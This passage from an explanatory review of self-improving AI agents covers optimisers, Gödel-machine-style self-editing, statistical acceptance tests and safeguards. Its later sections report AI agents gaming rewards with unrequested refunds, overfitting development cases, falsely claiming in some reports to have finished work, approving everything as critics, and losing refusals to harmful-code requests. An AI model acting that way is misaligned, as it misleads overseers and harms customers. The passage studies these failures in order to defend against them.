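The dashes mark two GEPA results that Xue and Yang left out of the count because they didn't come from GEPA's usual final selection. Of the other 14 comparisons, the open-ended method won 12, tied one and lost one by 0.21 percentage points.

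That record is less decisive than it looks. The 14 comparisons use only eight open-ended runs, since most are compared with both rivals, and each score comes from a single run. One of the wins over GEPA was by one question out of 1,400, and both wins over SkillOpt on OfficeQA were by four out of 172. The lead is very large only on LiveMath with GPT-5.5. The results support the claim that a strong optimiser can do about as well without a script, and sometimes much better.

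It also needed fewer trial runs. The median run used 34.3% of the tokens that SkillOpt's budget allowed for the agent's attempts. The optimiser's own token use was not consistently lower, and in three settings it slightly exceeded SkillOpt's budget.

To check whether GPT-5.5 simply knew how to write a better document, Xue and Yang had it rewrite the starting document once, without seeing examples or running the agent. On SearchQA, this raised the scores to 69.0% with Qwen and 83.6% with GPT-5.5, still below the open-ended results. On LiveMath, it lowered the scores to 27.4% and 34.7%, respectively. Feedback from attempts was therefore essential on LiveMath and useful on SearchQA.

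The ranking reversed with a weaker optimiser. With the medium-sized Qwen3.5-27B as the optimiser and Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks, the open-ended method scored lower than SkillOpt on both LiveMath (0.4919 against 0.5887) and SearchQA (0.6807 against 0.7157). When the 4B model was the optimiser, it couldn't produce a valid action in the open-ended format, but SkillOpt ran to completion.

The budgets may explain part of this reversal. Xue and Yang limited the medium optimiser to the number of tokens GPT-5.5 had used in its open-ended runs, but SkillOpt kept its full budget. A weaker optimiser might need more attempts to find the same improvement. A developer with a medium-sized model should still start with a scripted method, since it did better on both benchmarks.

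### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's prompts, tools and steps are usually part of a program, and a coding agent can edit programs, including its own. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is built on this idea. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on coding benchmarks instead.

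The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The software tests the copy on a few tasks first, and on more if it does well. Every copy that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

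After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, and in a separate search the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools, ways to handle long contexts and a step in which the agent reviews candidate solutions. The models' weights never changed. The archive and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed, so the system couldn't rewrite its whole improvement procedure.

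A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agent to edit by the combined results of all its descendants. An agent with a poor score can therefore still be chosen if its descendants do well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule and changes what the agent reads before an edit. Earlier versions showed it one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt next to another agent's attempt at the same task.

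Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. If an edit to a faulty part repairs it with probability s, the chance that an edit helps is

s × (faulty parts among the suspects ÷ all the suspects).

Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the agent's code, one of them faulty. Let s be the chance that an edit to the faulty part fixes it. If the model picks a part to edit at random, its chance of fixing the fault is s/10. If a second task fails for the same reason and the two tasks share only three parts, the model can choose among those three, and the chance rises to s/3. If the two failures are unrelated, comparing them could lead the model to the wrong part.

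With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the same number of edits and test runs for both methods, the results were:

| Benchmark | Start | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, using the Polyglot agent | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, using the Polyglot agent | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

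The lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks. The Polyglot result is stronger, and the final agent scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 tasks. But removing the comparison between agents lowered the 60-task score to 74.6%, below the score of the older method without either kind of comparison. Differences of a few tasks are evidently within the noise, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs.

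The search took 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs for SWE-bench Verified and 40 hours for Polyglot, about the same as the older method. Later models may be able to reuse some of the results. The code that Qwen wrote for SWE-bench Verified raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0% without further search, which fine-tuned Qwen weights could not have done.

### Whether the improver has improved

A system can score higher after each round without being recursive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a study can measure: whether the system gets better at tasks, whether it keeps its earlier abilities, and whether it gets better at producing updates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as recursive if a lasting change affects how it produces its next improvement.

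Suppose an optimiser f_old raises the investor team's score from 60% to 70%, and a revised optimiser f_new then raises it from 70% to 78%. The second gain is smaller, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to fix, so the two gains don't show which optimiser is better. A fair test gives both optimisers the original team A_0 and the same budget, and checks whether

J(f_new(A_0)) > J(f_old(A_0)).

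*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind, with a common starting point and matched resources. It adds a control that runs the same improver without what it learned from earlier repairs, to check whether that knowledge helped. A further test is whether the improved improver can make a better revision of itself.

By this standard, Open-Ended Optimization isn't recursive. GPT-5.5 adapts its procedure during a run, but nothing it learns about optimising carries over to the next one. The Mendel Gödel Machine's lead over its predecessor shows that Liu and colleagues designed a better procedure, since they wrote the new kinds of comparison themselves.

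Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence when they compared the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit themselves, with a version in which the original agent made every edit. The self-editing version did better, which suggests that some of the changes made the agents better at editing agents. This works because editing an agent is a coding task, so learning to write better poetry, for example, would not give an agent the same advantage. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects by making the instructions for improvement editable too, and includes a similar comparison with a fixed improver.

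Lee and colleagues came close to the fair test as well. They had the original model carry out pipelines designed by the once-trained model and by the original. External judges preferred the results of the trained model's pipelines in 64% of verdicts. The same model did the work in both cases, so the pipelines must have been better. But the trained model had also run and judged the candidates during its search, so the gain could come from better judgement or more informative trial runs as well as better proposals. Most of the tasks had also supplied its training data.

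The second cycle produced a larger gain than the first on the three test tasks. Its version won 60.8% of verdicts against the previous one, compared with 53.9% in the first cycle. Lee and colleagues suggest that the improved optimiser and judge may partly explain the larger gain. With two cycles and three tasks, the difference could also be chance, and a third cycle on new tasks would better test whether the gains keep growing.

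## Testing an improvement and running a team that changes itself

Whether an optimiser adds one sentence to a prompt or rewrites an agent's code, someone has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. The development score can't settle this alone, because the optimiser used it to choose the new version. A sensible acceptance test goes in this order:

1. Freeze the old and new teams and run both on a sealed test set, made up of tasks that no one has used to write or choose a version.
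2. Repeat the runs, and the learning process itself, to find out how much the results vary.
3. Count the cost of the search, and compare the new team with what the old one could achieve for the same money.
4. Run the new team on a different model.
5. Try it on a different type of task.

A team that fails only the last two steps can still be worth using, as long as its model and tasks stay the same.

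### Selection by luck

In the first section's example, twenty versions of a team would all score 60% in the long run, but the winner scored about 73% on 50 development tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069,

and the highest of twenty independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, which accounts for the false gain of 13 points.

On 200 sealed tasks the standard error is 3.5 points, so the winner would score between 53% and 67% about 95% of the time, and the gain would almost certainly disappear. With only 50 sealed tasks the range is 46% to 74%, and a second lucky score could be mistaken for confirmation. It is also easy to turn sealed tasks into development tasks by using them to choose a version. This happens when a developer tests the runner-up after a bad result, and then the next version.

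Real versions face the same 50 tasks, so they share some of their luck. If shared luck accounts for half the variance, the winner's false gain falls to about 9 points. Real versions also differ in quality. In the model that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is

s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread in true quality and e the chance error that the versions don't share. If both are 7 points, the winner of twenty leads the average by about 18 points, and half of that is luck. With 200 development tasks, e falls to 3.5 points and luck accounts for only a fifth of the lead.

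Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over about 20 rounds, then testing the results on 600 tasks the models had never used. When a model used 16 tasks to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unseen tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the models sorted bank customers' questions, the scores they used to choose between versions rose by 12.5 points, but their accuracy on unseen tasks stayed about the same.

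GEPA's search has the same problem when its selection set is tiny. These are the improvements, in points, that Hu and Tang measured with 16 selection tasks:

| Task | On the 16 selection tasks | On 600 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' questions | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Grade-school maths | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection tasks, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. The published GEPA results used separate test sets, so they don't contain this error. The small set left enough budget for about ten times as many rewrites, and GEPA's real gains were about as large as with 256 tasks. A developer can therefore search with few tasks, but shouldn't report the score from those tasks.

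Hu and Tang suggest scoring the first and current versions on 64 tasks that the search never uses. This check removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the search budget. An error of almost 6 points is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

A lucky score can also block later progress, because every new version has to beat it. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search over harnesses, which are everything around an agent's model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. One version scored so high by luck that the search rejected the next eight candidates. The remedy was to measure each accepted version again before judging the next candidate. In another search, three accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

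### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Statistical tests can reject many versions that score better only by chance. Shawn (2026), in *PACE: Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents* (unrelated to the study of debate costs also called *PACE*), found that when a simple rule kept any change that scored better, 30 to 100% of the accepted changes were false improvements. A sequential test cut this share to about zero. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also replace the simple rule with a more conservative one for edits to skill documents.

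But strict tests also reject good changes. In Hu and Tang's experiments on sorting questions by type, an ordinary significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement compared with keeping the best version. None of the rules they tested over complete runs reliably did better than keeping the best version. This is a good reason to put effort into the final sealed test before adding a complicated rule at every step.

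If a team never stops changing, a 5% risk of error per change adds up. One solution is to allow a 2.5% risk for the first change, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total stays below 5%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a shrinking allowance like this, but does not prove that its complete method is safe when the agent itself proposes the changes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves a guarantee for systems that both require a minimum gain on validation data and limit how complex the learner can become.

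### Fitting the visible tasks

A high development score can also come from learning the development tasks too closely. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to improve five working agents. The coding agents had no access to the sealed cases or scoring rules. Across 25 attempts, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on development cases but only 1.8 on sealed cases from the same pool. Only five versions differed clearly from the original agent, and two of those were worse.

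One coding agent sorted tasks by keyword and wrote separate instructions for each category it could see. Its version scored 59.4 points higher on the development cases but 15.1 points lower on the sealed ones.

The coding agents' own reports could not replace testing. In 9 of 61 final reports on building or improving an agent, the coding agents claimed to have completed work that their records showed they hadn't.

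### Repeated runs

Two runs of an unchanged team can give different scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version on the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which was typical in the study.

Repeating the same tasks can't replace adding new ones, because it only measures more precisely how the team does on the tasks it already has. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems. Repetition could narrow the uncertainty about new problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. If the old and new investor teams disagree on a fifth of all tasks, detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 600 sealed tasks.

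To test a team that keeps learning, the developer has to repeat the learning as well as the final test. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two methods that store lessons, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, three times each on web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the results varied more than those of an agent without memory. An early success or failure changes what the agent stores, which affects every later task.

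The order of the tasks mattered even more. On the benchmark WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points with the tasks in their usual order, which starts with the easier ones. The gain wasn't statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points compared with having no memory.

Some of the stored lessons recommended using programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. Better information about the tasks and the environment closed 31% of the performance gap. Anyone testing the investor team should therefore let it learn from the same records several times, in different orders.

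### The cost of the search

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared an evolved harness with repeated attempts using the original one. Each method had a budget of five rounds or attempts per task. These are averages over three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

| Method | Without tests for the tasks | With tests |
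|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |

The right-hand column gives repeated attempts an advantage, because the tests can identify a successful one. But repeated attempts also did better when the model had to choose among its own answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues then ran the search on 45 tasks, used ten to choose a version and held out 34. The average on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search.

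On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also revise the harness while playing. But each game had its own revisions, so this is closer to a very good retry than to a lasting improvement.

The search can be cheap. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports a search that cost $4.03 and produced an agent that solved 73 of the same 89 tasks, matching the best of nine existing harnesses. For a large search, the developer should divide the cost by the number of tasks the team is likely to handle before its model or job changes.

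### A new model and a new type of task

Improvements carry over to other models in some studies but not in others. In *SelfSearch*, agents improved with one model also scored 1.7 to 4.2 points above the original agent when run on another. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 helped every other model tested. In *VERSE* (2026), however, the average gain from ten harnesses fell to about zero when the model changed.

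*VERSE* offers a plausible explanation. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as misplacing quotation marks in a command, still help after the switch, but fixes for problems specific to one model don't. For the investor team, the rule about purchase dates would probably help any model, while a reminder not to round prices might help only the model that rounded them.

*SEAGym* (2026) shows that testing only on the original model and tasks can be misleading. A harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score by 5.5 points on familiar types of task, but lowered it by 7.5 on unfamiliar ones. It also lowered the score of another model, GLM, by 7.3 points on the familiar types. Prompts in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) mostly kept their benefit with new models, but were specific to the task. Changing only the model may therefore be easier than giving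 the team a new task.

### LinkedIn's support agent

LinkedIn has tested a system of this kind on real users. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions, handles cancellations and passes difficult cases to the right human team. An evolutionary search changes the agent's prompts. Language models and fixed rules score each prompt's results, the best prompts survive, and a model combines and alters them to make new ones. Any prompt that breaks LinkedIn's business rules scores zero or is kept out of the selection, however well it does otherwise.

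The search usually runs once a week. New prompts have to pass offline tests before they reach users in stages, and the system can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. People write the business rules and label samples to check the judging models. Wang, Tu and colleagues don't mention anyone having to approve each new prompt.

For two weeks, half the users got the new system and half the old one, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed way of looking up articles:

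| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved without a human | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a human | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Cases sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

The first two results come from tens of thousands of conversations, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The third comes from only 356 labelled decisions per system, but the difference is large. If a customer gives up, their question might also count as resolved without a human. But customer satisfaction and the other measures LinkedIn monitored didn't get worse.

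This is strong evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but weaker evidence that changing itself made it better. The new system also decided for itself when to look up articles, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of this from the effect of the prompt search. The experiment lasted two weeks, which covers only about two rounds of a weekly search. Comparing the new system with a frozen copy of itself would show what the continuing changes add. Wang, Tu and colleagues also don't say how much the search costs.

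The separate test of the prompt search is much less convincing. After two rounds, the best prompt's accuracy had risen from 66.7% to 73.3%, a gain of only two cases in a 30-case test. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt could easily produce a gain that small by chance.

### A grocery assistant and its judge

*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that fills a grocery basket through conversation, a project by the companies DoorDash and Metis. Few requests have a single right answer, so a model judges each conversation against a list of yes-or-no checks covering shopping, personal preferences, conversation and safety.

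Before improving the team, Herrera and colleagues used GEPA to rewrite the judge's prompt, comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. With the new prompt, the judge counts an item as bought only if the record shows that the assistant selected it, and marks a slice of cake as a failure if the customer asked for a whole one. Agreement with people rose from 84.1% to 91.4%. These figures match the unweighted average of three areas, excluding safety, where agreement was 100% before and after the change. Agreement on personal preferences was still only 80.2%.

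They then compared two ways to improve the team's prompts, testing each on 238 conversations that the search hadn't used. Improving each agent separately gave a pass rate of 77.1%, and improving all the prompts together gave 84.7%. The joint search could, for example, teach the lead agent to pass on a customer's preferences, which no change to the receiving agent could achieve. The joint search also rejected any new set of prompts that lowered the safety score. When the agents learned separately, the one that searched for preferences did not improve on new cases, apparently because it had fitted the selection cases too closely.

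The judge's errors limit what a search like this can achieve. If one in five verdicts on preferences is wrong, the optimiser can raise the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and improvements that the judge misses don't raise it. Herrera and colleagues didn't run the search with both the old and the new judge, so they didn't measure how much the better judge helped. They also report no results with live customers, no score for the original prompts and no cost. People supplied the labels for the judge, but the published procedure has no step in which a person approves a change to the team.

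### When a better team behaves worse

Searching for higher scores can worsen behaviour that the scores don't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise from an agent's own learning, without an attacker. They tested changes to model weights, memory, tools and pipelines.

In one experiment, a coding agent collected lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. In another, AFlow searched for a pipeline that would write better short programs. Shao and colleagues then gave both systems requests for harmful code:

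| System | Requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the lessons | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Agent with the lessons | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| AFlow's starting pipeline | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| AFlow's final pipeline | 5.6% | 83.1% |

The final pipeline wrote three answers and tended to choose the most detailed. This could explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time and the pipeline chooses any answer over a refusal, it refuses only when all three attempts do, which is 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts probably weren't fully independent, but a voting step can weaken refusals without anyone adding a harmful instruction.

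The cause of the drop in the memory experiment is less clear. The lessons may have encouraged the agent to complete every coding task, or a long text about programming may have drawn its attention away from the danger. Adding neutral text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

Shao and colleagues also gave models 40 invented histories in which a shortcut, such as offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for, had earned good ratings. Leading models followed the shortcut against the interests of the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in real use. In a longer simulation, a service agent behaved well until it gave an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It soon began giving refunds much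 more freely.

Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

The refund habit is an example of reward gaming, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A team that can change itself may have more opportunities for this, since it may have access to its scoring program or stored feedback. The search then keeps the change because the higher score looks like progress.

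### How a bad change persists and spreads

If the investor team misreads a date in one conversation, the mistake usually ends there, but if the team stores the rule "always use the later date", every later run starts with the mistake. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this persistence as the first of three ways in which self-change makes faults and attacks more serious. A harmful instruction that an outsider inserts into one task can also remain in memory, tools or weights after the outsider has gone.

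A bad change can also affect later changes. Runs with the wrong dates may become training examples, or lead a judging model to accept similar answers, which makes the fault harder to detect in the next round. The bad change can also reach other agents through shared memory or tools. If a second team has copied the investor team's lessons, deleting the rule from the investor team doesn't remove it from the second team.

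Lin and colleagues also point out that safety checks normally rely on something that stays fixed. If the team can edit its own checks, a search for higher scores may weaken them. Their survey supports parts of this account with experiments from different systems, but doesn't show how often the whole sequence occurs in ordinary use.

### Safeguards and their costs

Saving every change as a new version lets a developer see what changed and undo it. At LinkedIn, prompts, search settings and evaluators all have versions, and the agent keeps no other long-term memory. This slows learning, because lessons from conversations can't help anyone until the next release. No experiment there isolates the benefit of versioning.

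Restoring an old version can work better than trying to correct a bad one. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its lessons only as references, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Removing the lessons should bring refusals back to about 99.4%, because the model's weights hadn't changed. A safety reminder in AFlow's pipeline had even less effect, raising refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. But restoring an old version discards any good changes made since, and it can't take back a refund or an email. When LinkedIn's search index contained bad material, sending questions to a backup collection known to be safe cut recovery from hours to minutes.

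The team shouldn't be able to edit its evaluator. *AgentSWE* keeps its scoring rules outside the coding agents' workspace, and *HarnessEvolve* (2026) has a separate agent check each edit for leaked answers and too many added examples. The results from CoMAS show why the evaluator should be independent. When the critics' verdicts set the rewards directly, the agents learned to approve everything. But someone has to update a fixed evaluator when policies change. Scores from the old and new evaluators aren't comparable, so the developer has to test the old team again with the new one.

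The evaluator also has to test behaviour that the main score ignores, such as refusing harmful requests. The grocery project, for example, vetoes any change that lowers its safety score. If that score is noisy, the veto would block close to half of the changes that have no real effect on safety. More safety tests or repeated runs would reduce the noise but require more computation.

Permission limits are more dependable when software enforces them. Shao and colleagues gave models software projects that contained hidden malicious code. Telling the models to check for danger raised the most cautious model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%, so it still accepted almost a third of the projects. A team that can't install outside software doesn't depend on the model to notice the danger. But the limit has to cover every way a change can enter the system. In one framework that Lin and colleagues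 tested, a security scanner stopped only 1 of 40 attacks that used the system's learning process. These studies don't measure how much harm permission limits prevent, and the limits rule out some useful changes. For example, an extractor that can only read the broker's records can't install a better program for opening scanned records.

Human review suits changes that are rare or hard to undo, such as new permissions, a new evaluator or a rule about refunds. Reviewing every change takes too long for a team that changes often. Twenty changes a week at 15 minutes each take five hours. Reviewers also disagree. LinkedIn had three trained reviewers label support chats as a reference for its automatic evaluation, and they agreed 92% of the time. Reading a change isn't enough to judge it, since a reviewer could easily have approved AFlow's final pipeline. The reviewer also needs to see the results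 of the sealed and safety tests next to the edit.
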